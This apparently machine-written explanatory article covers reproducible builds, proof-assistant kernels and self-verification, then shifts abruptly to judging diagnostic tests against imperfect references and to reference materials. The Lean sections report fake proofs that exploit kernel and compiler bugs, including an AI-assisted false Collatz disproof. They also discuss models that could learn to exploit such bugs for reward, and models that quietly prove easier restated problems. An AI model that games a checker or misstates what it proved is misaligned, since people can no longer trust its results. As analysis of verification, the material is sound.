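Most people download finished programs instead of building them, so they need a way to check whether a download came from its published source. Reproducible builds provide one. Developers remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time or the folder names that caused Wheeler's first GCC comparison to fail, so that the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. People in different places can then build the program and compare their copies with the published one. If an attacker has changed the program on the publisher's computer, their copies will differ from the published one.

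Wheeler points out that reproducible builds protect against attacks on the build process only if nobody has tampered with the tools. If everybody uses the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered file. Building the tools from a seed such as hex0 addresses this problem, but it protects people only if they use the resulting compiler or use it to check their ordinary downloaded one by double-compiling.

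Building from a seed also removes the hiding place that Thompson found. In his harmless example, the number 11 disappeared from the compiler's source but remained in its executable. If people build every compiler from source, somebody has to write that number somewhere in the chain. The same is true of a secret password.

Guix also relies on executables other than the 357-byte seed. At the time of the 2023 announcement, a 25-megabyte copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, ran the first build steps. It was about 70,000 times as large as the seed. The build also ran on an existing Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, and a tampered kernel could change files as the compilers wrote them. *parts.rst*, the live-bootstrap step list by Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues, describes how that project avoids this. By default, it starts with a tiny kernel that its programmers also wrote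 in hex0 code. People still have to trust the processor and the firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer.

They also have to trust that someone has actually read the source code, and read it carefully. A person can check hex0 in an afternoon, but a malicious line in the source of M2-Planet or GCC would pass through the chain, because each compiler would translate it faithfully. Somebody therefore has to read all the source too, including 31 patches to one version of TinyCC. This is much easier than searching through machine code, but it is still an enormous task.

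### Why the program that finds a proof can be unreliable

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows an exact rule. Most also help find proofs, using search methods too complicated for anyone to be sure they contain no bugs.

The code that searches for an answer doesn't need to be free of bugs, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If a program claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, however the program found them. A proof assistant can likewise send every proof its search finds through a small checker called a kernel. If the search makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so the user loses some time but doesn't end up with a false theorem.

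*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration in algebra, describes how this works in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. People write in a convenient language, and a program called the elaborator translates it into the very simple language of the kernel, the smallest and most trusted part of Lean. The paper calls a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement a soundness bug. One such bug is enough to make every statement provable, because anything follows from a contradiction.

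*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two designs for proof assistants. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant writes out the whole proof so that a separate small program can check it. In the LCF design, named after an early prover, a theorem is a protected type of data that only the kernel's functions can create. The proof search can call those functions in any order. The LCF design saves the memory needed to store the proof, but a stored proof can be rechecked with other programs. Paulson also wants proofs to be readable, because a sceptical mathematician may see any checker as just more computer code.

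### What Gödel's theorem forbids

John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) puts the kernel of HOL Light, an LCF-style prover, at about 400 lines. Even a program this short can contain mistakes. A proof assistant seems like an ideal tool for finding them, so the obvious idea is to have it prove that its own kernel is sound.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this. A formal system is consistent if nobody can use its rules to prove both a statement and its negation. Take any system T that can express a certain amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, and let Con(T) be the statement that T is consistent. Gödel showed that:

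if T is consistent, then T cannot prove Con(T)

If T is inconsistent, it can prove anything, including its own consistency. A proof of T's consistency from within T would show that T is inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem rules out a complete proof of a kernel's soundness in the kernel's own logic. If the kernel accepted only true statements, it would never accept 0 = 1, so its logic would be consistent. A proof of soundness in that logic would therefore also prove the logic's consistency, and the theorem shows that no consistent logic of this kind can prove its own consistency.

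But someone can still prove that a system is consistent by using stronger assumptions, or can prove the consistency of a weaker version of it. Harrison did both. HOL Light's logic, HOL, includes an axiom that an infinite set exists. Harrison proved two things:

HOL proves Con(HOL without the axiom of infinity)

HOL + I proves Con(HOL)

Both proofs need a set large enough to contain a model of the logic, which is a collection of objects for which all the logic's rules hold. If the collection includes a smaller set, it must also have room for the set of all that set's subsets. Without the axiom of infinity, the set of whole numbers is large enough, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets. Plain HOL can prove that the set of whole numbers exists. With the axiom, the model needs a much larger infinite set, and the extra assumption I is that such a set exists.

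A person who doubts that HOL is consistent will learn little from the second proof, since it assumes even more than HOL does. But Harrison was mainly worried about programming mistakes, such as a rule that confuses two variables with the same name. Such a mistake would have blocked both proofs. A bug in HOL Light could still have let it accept a bad proof about itself, but someone can record the steps and check them in another prover.

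Harrison verified a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel, and left out the rules for introducing new definitions. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added those rules and proved that a working kernel written in CakeML follows them.

### A compiler that compiles itself inside a proof

CakeML is a programming language and a compiler for it. Its developers wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, and proved that it translates every program correctly. Normally they would have needed another compiler to turn this function into an executable, and that compiler might have contained Thompson's alterations.

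Instead, they made HOL4 work through the compilation of the compiler's own source as a proof, one logical step at a time. If M is the resulting machine code, this gives two theorems:

for every program p, compile(p) behaves like p

compile(the compiler's source) = M

M therefore behaves like the compiler's source. No other compiler has produced any of M, so none could have inserted a password. An attacker could still tamper with HOL4, which is an ordinary executable, but would have to make it accept a false proof rather than just add code. The result also depends on whether the developers described the processor correctly.

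### Letting a simple checker admit a more powerful one

A very small kernel can be slow because every proof must include every step. Jared Davis's prover Milawa avoids this by using a simple checker to verify a more powerful one. Davis's 2009 dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, begins with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of logic and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it and arguing about it.

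Call this checker A. Davis then wrote a more capable checker, B, that can take several of A's steps at once. Before anyone relies on B, A has to accept a proof that:

for every formula φ, if B accepts a proof of φ, then A would accept some proof of φ

Once A has accepted this, people who trust A can trust B. They can then use B to approve an even more capable checker, C, and so on. The last one is a full theorem prover that can search for proofs by itself. The proof that A would have needed might be too long for any computer to store, but as Moore explains in *Milawa*, nobody has to produce it, because it is enough to know that it exists.

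Davis used the last prover in the series to find the proofs that justified B, C and the rest, including itself. The prover wrote those proofs in a form that A could check, so the certification wasn't circular. A mistake in the last prover would have led A to reject a proof. An unapproved tool can therefore produce most of the evidence for its own approval, provided that something already approved can check that evidence.

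Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this because A proves only that B adds nothing new, not that A's own theorems are true. For the same reason, the process can't make A any more trustworthy. If A were inconsistent, it could accept a worthless B. Milawa therefore needs an outside check on its starting point. Davis and Magnus Myreen provided one in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015), where they proved in HOL4 that Milawa's 2,000-line kernel is sound and extended the result to the machine code that runs it.

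Moving from "someone can prove φ" to φ itself is harder inside a single logic. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a principle of this kind to HOL but needed a stronger assumption. Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, raises the same difficulty for AI agents that have to approve their successors.

### More proofs from AI, and more depending on the kernel

In 2026 these kernels became much more important, because AI models began to write proofs that nobody could read in full. In August, Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The proof is about 13 million lines long and contains 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Reading one line per second without stopping would take 150 days. Computational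 Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and also put its results into Lean.

The platform Claude used for the Fermat proof checks each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depends on are true. In principle, two theorems could each pass by relying on the other. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the whole proof as one project, which would fail if the reasoning were circular. They confirmed that the proof rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, rechecked it with Lean's kernel, and then checked it with nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language.

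The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as if they came from someone trying to trick them. It recommends increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What the user learns |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted this proof, given the files it builds on |
| List of axioms | Whether the proof, or anything it depends on, has gaps or extra assumptions |
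| lean4checker | Whether the kernel accepts the stored proofs when it checks them again, in case a program bypassed it |
| comparator | Whether the proof passes after a build in a sealed-off environment, and proves the exact statement the user wrote |

A fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why the tick marks aren't enough. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's function for taking a piece out of a string of text. By its logical definition, the function gives an empty string when the starting position is far beyond the end, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean lets a proof use compiled code for speed, so Trail of Bits could prove that one string was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction prove Fermat's theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed its usual tick marks. The kernel had no bug,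 but the proof assumed the compiler was correct, and this assumption appeared in the list of axioms.

### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels sometimes have bugs too. On his blog Machine Logic, Paulson says that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he helped create. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that Lean 3's kernel never had a known soundness bug, but that some appeared in Lean 4 after its developers added features to make it faster.

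Carneiro argues that trying harder won't prevent such bugs, and that ordinary testing seldom finds them because they occur in cases the programmer never considered. Lean4Lean is a second complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean itself. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. Carneiro also wants to prove that Lean4Lean is correct, though Gödel's theorem means the proof will have to assume that some stronger theory is consistent. While working on it, he found a mistake in an earlier proof of his own about Lean's logic, and several of his theorems became conjectures again. The mistake didn't affect his argument that the logic is sound, but it shows that people can miss errors when they check proofs by hand.

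Two soundness bugs became known within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and comparator was safe from it.

The other was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had worked on CakeML and the HOL proofs, published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that it exploited a bug.

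skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation. When someone defines a new type of data, the definition can refer to other types and give them parameters. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the type's fields, Lean's kernel could drop it without checking it, so a meaningless expression could hide there. Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug in how it checked expressions that take one field out of a record. The disproof used an expression that Lean's kernel never examined and that nanoda examined but wrongly accepted.

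Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, so the newest version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the design of that part. Writing it in a different programming language didn't protect it from a fault in the design.

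This problem differs from the one Knight and Leveson found, where programs failed together because the students who wrote them had made similar mistakes. The two Lean checkers had different bugs and might never have failed together on an ordinary proof. But someone trying to fool both needs only one proof that exploits both bugs. The rate at which two checkers fail together on ordinary proofs is therefore weak evidence of how well they will withstand a deliberate search, and AI models make that kind of search much easier.

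More independent checkers still help, since an attacker has to find a usable bug in each one. Lean's developers released a fix three days after the disproof appeared. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), they warned that the bug could fool even comparator and promised to support more independent kernels. Comparator can now run nanoda as well, according to Lean's documentation. The developers also turned the bug into Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a permanent test for many different checkers.

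An AI model might also learn to exploit such bugs without anyone asking it to. Developers train models to write proofs by rewarding the proofs that the checker accepts, so a model that exploits a soundness bug gets the same reward as one that finds a real proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet on whether this will happen. Max, one of the bettors, expects it to, because this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat.

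### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and Kumar, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models and incorrect axioms. He said this before AI models began searching for kernel bugs, but the problem he described remains.

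Suppose someone writes Fermat's theorem with the conditions that n is greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number meets both, so the theorem is true only because it covers no cases. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it. A contradiction like this can be very hard to see in a statement with dozens of technical conditions. Rute (2025) warns that AI-written proofs can look convincing because of inconsistent assumptions placed before the theorem, though he said this had been rare so far. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes models that rewrite a problem as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent.

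Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually safe in this respect. A person wrote the one-line formal statement, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Comparator confirmed that Claude had proved exactly that statement, and the project also derived Mathlib's own version from it. Even if Claude had misdefined something in the middle of the proof, the final theorem would still have had to follow from it. But readers can't rely on the intermediate theorems as they can on the final one. Some carry the names of famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, although Claude proved only the restricted versions it needed. The project's documentation warns people not to cite them as the general theorems. The final statement of the Navier–Stokes problem involves much more complicated ideas, so a reader has to check more definitions before knowing what OpenAI proved.

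Writing down everything people want from a piece of software is even harder. In April 2026, kirancodes reported testing lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs, by feeding it large numbers of altered files. The tests found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, where a file whose stated size was enormous could make the program fail. Nobody had written a specification for that part, so there was nothing to prove about it. The other was in the software that runs all compiled Lean programs. The proofs relied on that software being correct, but a 156-byte file could make it write past the end of its memory.

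## Assessing a laboratory test that is better than its reference

Laboratories have no conclusive way to check a diagnosis, so a company that develops a new test for an infection usually has to compare it with an older test, which also makes mistakes. If the new test is better, it will be right in many of the cases where the two disagree, but the comparison counts every disagreement as an error by the new test.

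Laboratories describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the percentage of people with the condition who test positive, and its specificity, the percentage of people without the condition who test negative. Prevalence is the percentage of a group who have the condition.

### How a poor reference penalises a good test

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, a prevalence of 20 percent. The older test, which serves as the reference, has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. It finds 160 of the infections, misses 40 and gives false positives for 16 of the 800 uninfected patients. If the new test is perfect, the comparison looks like this:

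| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| New test negative | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

Anyone who takes the reference as correct will calculate a sensitivity of 160 ÷ 176, or 91 percent, and a specificity of 784 ÷ 824, or 95 percent. The perfect test seems to miss 16 infections and give 40 false positives. A worse test that made exactly the same mistakes as the reference would score 100 percent on both measures. The same can happen when human labels are the reference for an AI judge.

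*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives general formulas for these distortions. If the two tests make their errors independently, the reference's false positives lower the new test's apparent sensitivity, and its missed infections lower the apparent specificity. The loss of apparent sensitivity can be severe when few people are infected. At a prevalence of 2 percent, the same reference would find 16 of 20 infections and give about 20 false positives. A perfect new test would agree with only 16 of these roughly 36 positive results, for an apparent sensitivity of 45 percent. Testing more patients would make this figure more precise but would not correct the error.

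A test's measured accuracy can therefore depend as much on the choice of reference as on the test itself. *Clinical performance of Abbott ID NOW™ COVID-19 2.0 rapid molecular point-of-care test* compares a rapid COVID-19 test with three laboratory tests that use PCR, a method of copying genetic material until there is enough to detect. All four tests had results for the same 1,630 people. The rapid test was positive for 87.7 percent of the people who were positive on one PCR test, 81.2 percent of those positive on another and 71.6 percent of those positive on the third. That third test, from the US Centers for Disease Control, was positive for 401 people, and each of the other PCR tests was negative for 97 of them. The comparison can't show whether the third test found infections that the others missed or gave more false positives.

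The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, deals with this partly by specifying which terms companies should use. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the method generally agreed to be the best available. For comparisons with any other method, companies should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". This stops them from presenting agreement as accuracy, but it doesn't help them show that their test is better than the one it is compared with.

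### Retesting only the disagreements

This problem became important in the 1990s, when companies introduced DNA tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories had relied on growing the bacterium in cell culture, which almost never gave a false positive but missed many infections. Because the new tests could detect tiny amounts of bacterial DNA, many of their apparent false positives were probably real infections.

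Researchers tried to give the new tests credit for these infections by using discrepant analysis. They ran a third test, called the resolver, on the specimens where the new test and culture disagreed. If the resolver contradicted culture, they changed the culture result and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, show the effect with data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test detected proteins from the bacterium, and PCR was the resolver. The protein test found 20 of the 23 infections that culture had found, a sensitivity of 87.0 percent. It was also positive for seven patients with negative cultures, and PCR confirmed four of those infections. Of the three infections the protein test had apparently missed, PCR was negative for one. After the PCR results were counted, the protein test had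 found 24 of 26 infections, which raised its sensitivity to 92.3 percent.

Discrepant analysis does not retest patients who were negative on both original tests, 294 people in this case. Some of them may have had infections that the new test missed, but the method counts all their negative results as correct.

A retest can therefore raise the apparent agreement but never lower it. If the resolver agrees with the new test, a disagreement becomes an agreement, and if it doesn't, nothing changes. FDA illustrates this with 220 imaginary patients. The new test and the older one agree on 211 of them. A perfect resolver agrees with the new test in eight of the nine disagreements, so the agreement rises from 95.9 to 99.5 percent. FDA points out that even flipping a coin would raise it. Nine flips would bring it to about 98 percent on average.

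In this example, both tests missed the same six infections. The new test's true sensitivity was 86.3 percent. The original comparison put it at 90.9 percent and discrepant analysis raised that to 97.8 percent, so the attempted correction made the estimate much worse. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, had warned that the method overstates accuracy even when the resolver is perfect. An imperfect resolver can add to the overstatement if it shares a cause of error with the new test. For instance, stray DNA in a specimen might cause false positives in two DNA tests.

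Discrepant analysis is equivalent to taking the majority result of three tests. When the first two agree, the third can't change the majority, so it isn't needed. The method is partly circular because the new test's own result helps determine the answer it is judged against.

*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) defends the method, concluding that, for DNA tests for chlamydia, the method's estimates of specificity are only slightly biased and usually better than those from culture alone. The estimates of sensitivity are less reliable because they depend heavily on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100 percent or slightly lower. When most patients are uninfected, even a tiny false-positive rate produces many false positives relative to the number of real infections.

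If the resolver is a true reference standard, researchers can correct the bias by also retesting some of the patients on whom the tests agreed. In FDA's example, they could retest all 40 patients who were positive on both tests and a random third of the 171 who were negative on both. That third would contain about two of the six missed infections, so they would multiply the number found there by three. They would then have a total of 51 infections, of which the new test had found 44, giving the correct sensitivity of 86.3 percent.

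Retesting disagreements still helps explain why they happened. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated its disagreements but left the accuracy figures unchanged. Other studies still recalculate accuracy after retesting. In 2024, *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested disagreements between two tests for respiratory viruses, then judged both tests against the majority of the three results.

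### Combining several references

Alonzo and Pepe proposed a composite reference standard instead. Researchers combine the results of several older tests by a fixed rule that leaves out the new test's result. For example, they might count a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive. Under this rule, they have to run PCR on everyone with a negative culture, including people who also tested negative on the new test.

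In the chlamydia data, PCR was positive for two of the 294 patients whom discrepant analysis had left out. The composite reference therefore found 29 infections. The protein test had detected 24 of them, a sensitivity of 82.8 percent. If nine of the 294 had been positive instead of two, the sensitivity would have been 67 percent, but discrepant analysis would still have given 92.3 percent.

Running PCR on hundreds of negative specimens is expensive, but researchers can test a random half of them and count each positive result twice. Alonzo and Pepe calculate that this would have increased the statistical uncertainty (standard error) of the sensitivity estimate by only 15 percent.

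The choice of rule involves a compromise. If one positive result is enough, the composite misses fewer infections but collects the false positives of every test in it. If all the tests must be positive, it has few false positives but misses more infections. Subtil and colleagues consider a new test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent. The two older tests each have a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the prevalence is 10 percent, and all the errors are independent. Their formulas give these results:

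| Reference | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One older test | 56% | 86% |
| Positive if either older test is positive | 49% | 88% |
| Positive only if both older tests are positive | 85% | 85% |
| Discrepant analysis | 94% | 89% |

Discrepant analysis comes closest to the truth here, and the composite that accepts either positive result gives a worse estimate of sensitivity than a single older test does. A composite's accuracy depends on its rule for combining results, so researchers need to know something about the older tests' errors before they choose a rule. Subtil and colleagues still don't consider discrepant analysis the safe choice in medicine, because it tends to overstate a test's accuracy, which they think has more serious ethical consequences than understating it.

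A reference can also include symptoms, scans and other clinical evidence. FDA suggests that a panel of experts might write the criteria, preferably before anyone collects specimens. If the panel had already seen the new test's results, it could choose criteria that favoured the test.

### Estimating the accuracy of every test at once

Latent class analysis treats each patient's true condition as unknown, whereas the previous methods all eventually treat some result as correct. It estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results from all the tests.

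Let p be the prevalence, and let Se and Sp stand for the sensitivity and specificity of tests 1 and 2. If the tests make errors independently, the proportion of people who are positive on both is:

p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

The first part is the infected people whom both tests detect, and the second is the uninfected people for whom both give false positives. There are similar equations for the other three combinations of results. But the four proportions add up to 1, so two tests provide only three independent observations. There are five unknowns: the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the prevalence. Many different sets of values would therefore fit the data equally well.

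Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by using the same two tests in a second population with a different prevalence. It provides three more observations but adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are now six of each. With three tests, one population is enough:

| Tests | Populations | Independent observations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
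| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The equations for two tests in two populations still have two solutions. The second treats everyone infected as uninfected and vice versa, which implies that the tests are nearly always wrong. Researchers reject it by assuming that the established test does better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. In the school district, the Tine test was positive for only 14 of the 18 people who were positive on the Mantoux test. Its sensitivity would be 78 percent if the Mantoux test were always right, but Hui and Walter estimated it at 97 percent. They also estimated that fewer than 3 percent of people in the district had the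 disease, so a few false positives from the Mantoux test were enough to make the Tine test seem much less sensitive than it was.

Hui and Walter could partly check their estimates against 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria. Among these patients, the Mantoux test missed 3.0 percent of cases, compared with an estimate of 3.4 percent, and the Tine test missed 3.3 percent, compared with an estimate of 3.1 percent. This supports the estimates of missed cases, but it doesn't show whether the estimates of false positives were right, because all 362 patients had tuberculosis.

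The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. This assumption could fail if a sanatorium has more advanced cases and these are easier to detect. The populations must also have different prevalences, because otherwise the second only repeats the information from the first. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* assessed a test for a parasitic worm disease in African livestock, using live and slaughtered animals as the two populations, but found similar levels of disease in both. The researchers merged the groups and made up for the missing information with prior estimates of the prevalence and of the reference's accuracy, so their results partly depend on those estimates.

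The most troublesome assumption is that the tests make errors independently among patients with the same true condition. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that this often fails because the tests look for the same substance, or because they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated methods, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own two skin tests were much more alike.

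An example from Alonzo and Pepe shows how badly a shared fault can mislead the analysis. Suppose that half of a population is infected, and that three tests never give a false positive but all miss the same 20 percent of infections. Then 40 percent of people will test positive on all three tests and 60 percent will test negative on all three. An analysis that assumes the tests err independently can fit these results exactly with the wrong estimates, an infection rate of 40 percent and three perfect tests.

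Statisticians can allow for shared errors, but this adds unknowns. FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy, so it recommends reporting results from several models. Subtil and colleagues found that assuming shared errors where there are none also produces wrong answers. The data may not show which tests are likely to share errors, so someone has to judge that from how the tests work.

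Alonzo and Pepe also object that latent class analysis defines infection only as whatever best explains the test results, so a doctor can't easily tell what the accuracy figures refer to. With a composite reference, everyone knows what "infected" means, even if the definition is sometimes wrong. This is a good reason to prefer a composite for official accuracy figures. Latent class analysis is more useful as a cross-check, especially when the tests work in unrelated ways.

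### Waiting to see what happens to the patient

Sometimes researchers can use what happened to the patient as the reference instead of another laboratory test. *A retrospective observational study of 1000 consecutive patients* assesses a rapid test for the causes of meningitis and encephalitis, inflammations of the brain and its surrounding membranes. The researchers compared its results with other laboratory tests and with each patient's diagnosis on leaving hospital. They had this diagnosis for every patient, including those whose laboratory tests agreed, so they avoided the main fault of discrepant analysis.

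The diagnosis is an independent check only if the doctors reached it without using the new test. If they diagnosed meningitis because the new test was positive, the diagnosis is not independent evidence that the test result was correct.

Treatment can also make an accurate test look inaccurate. Suppose a test correctly identifies 100 people with an early infection that would make all of them seriously ill, and treatment cures 90. Someone who looks only at who later became ill would conclude that the test was wrong about those 90, and a more effective treatment would make the test look even worse.

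To avoid both problems, researchers can run the new test on stored specimens from patients whose outcomes they already know, since no doctor could have acted on the new test's result. FDA says accuracy figures from such collections may be acceptable if the specimens represent the patients who will use the test, including unclear cases. Using stored specimens doesn't remove the effect of treatment that patients received because of older tests.

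Judging a test by outcomes also changes what it is supposed to detect. A very sensitive test may find bacteria that are present but would never have caused harm, so researchers have to decide whether they want a positive result to predict infection or illness.

### How a reference material gets its value

Many tests measure an amount instead of giving a yes or no. To make their measurements agree, laboratories use reference materials, such as a batch of blood with a known concentration of lead. A producer of certified reference materials can measure the lead with a very accurate method and state the value and its uncertainty on a certificate.

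This is harder for antibodies, vaccines and other biological products, because laboratories often care about what the product does, which they can't work out from its weight. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore provides International Standards. *Availability and use of Standards in vaccine development* describes them as the highest level of reference material, with an arbitrary unit. For the first batch of a standard, laboratories in several countries test samples of the same material. WHO then assigns the material a value in international units (IU). For adalimumab, an antibody drug, the value was 500 IU for each of four biological activities, according to *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*.

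The new standard's first value can't be wrong because it defines the unit, just as the metal cylinder at Sèvres once defined the kilogram. The laboratories' study tests whether their results agree better when they all report them relative to the new standard. In the adalimumab study, the results did agree better.

A standard eventually runs out, and its replacement can't have an arbitrary value because people are already using the unit. Laboratories have to test the old and new batches side by side. If the old one contains 500 IU and the new one is 1.2 times as active, the new one contains 600 IU. Any error in this comparison carries over to the next replacement, where it may grow.

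*Preparation and qualification of internal rabies reference standards* describes a difference of this kind in materials that researchers were preparing as their own standards. One material measured 1.8 IU of rabies antibodies per millilitre against an earlier WHO standard, but 1.5 against a later one. Another fell from 2.9 to 2.5. Doctors commonly take 0.5 IU per millilitre as a sign that a rabies vaccine has worked. A blood sample that measured 0.55 against the earlier standard would fall below that limit against the later one.

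Laboratories avoid using up an International Standard by calibrating a working standard against it, as BIPM did to protect its cylinder. *Development and validation of a pseudotyped virus neutralization assay* describes a working standard for Lassa fever made from the plasma of recovered patients. Six measurements against the WHO standard gave it a value of 31.8 IU per millilitre, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.6 to 36.6. One link in an unbroken traceability chain can therefore still have an uncertainty of about 15 percent.

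### Materials that have to behave like blood

A reference material can have the right value and still make laboratories' results worse. Suppose two methods, A and B, both correctly read 100 on a patient's blood. A manufacturer sells a reference material with a true value of 100. Method A reads it correctly, but a preservative interferes with method B, which reads 80. The laboratory using B follows the instructions and increases all its readings by 25 percent. Its reading for the patient's blood is now 125, so the calibration has introduced an error and made the two methods disagree.

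A material is commutable if it behaves like a patient sample. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that commutability depends on both the material and the methods being compared, so a material may be commutable between methods A and C but not between A and B.

The WHO standard for cytomegalovirus, a virus that is dangerous to people with weak immune systems, has this problem. Its producers grew the virus in tissue culture because they couldn't get enough from patients. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that whole blood interfered with the measurement of the standard. International guidance requires producers to check for such problems, but they don't routinely do so. A proper study needs many laboratories and large amounts of patient material,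 which is often scarce.

Chinese researchers had a related difficulty when they calibrated a national standard for COVID-19 antibodies against the WHO standard. In *Establishment of national standard for anti-SARS-Cov-2 neutralizing antibody in China*, two methods both gave 580 IU per millilitre for one candidate material. For another, they gave 400 and 240, so the researchers had to assign it a separate value for each method. Those values can help laboratories that use the same method get consistent results, but they can't make the two methods agree.

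A replacement batch of a calibrator may also react differently from its predecessor, even if both have the correct value. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (Deprez, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case.

### Checking the laboratories

Even a good test can give bad results if a laboratory uses it badly. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends many laboratories the same specimens under code numbers and compares their answers with results it already knows.

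*Accuracy in HIV Rapid Testing among Laboratory and Non-laboratory Personnel in Zambia* reports two rounds of proficiency testing, with five specimens in each. In the second round, 27 testers gave a false result for a weakly positive specimen, compared with one to five for each of the other two positives. A set containing only strong positives would have hidden most of these errors. How well proficiency testing detects errors therefore depends on whether the organiser includes difficult cases.

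The code numbers hide the right answers from testers, but testers still know they are being checked. They may take extra care, repeat the measurement or give the specimen to their best technician. US rules require laboratories to handle these specimens like those of ordinary patients and forbid them to compare answers before the deadline. A stricter solution is blind testing, which disguises the specimen as a real patient's so that the result shows how the laboratory normally works. Blind testing is more expensive and difficult, because the organiser needs a believable patient, a doctor to submit the specimen and some way to keep the false result out of medical records.

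Organisers can also be wrong about the correct answer. *Practical considerations on redesigning internal quality control process* recommends commutable specimens, with target values from a reference method. Many organisers instead compare each laboratory with the average of others that use the same equipment. This identifies a laboratory that differs from its group, but it can't detect an equipment fault that the whole group shares.

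The specimens may be unsuitable too. *Commutability of external quality assessment materials for point‐of‐care glucose testing* tested three kinds on five portable glucose meters. It could not show that the commercial control material was commutable on any of them, but the researchers' own whole-blood specimens were commutable on three or four, depending on the glucose level. A laboratory assessed with the commercial material could fail even if its patients' results were right, or pass even if they were wrong.

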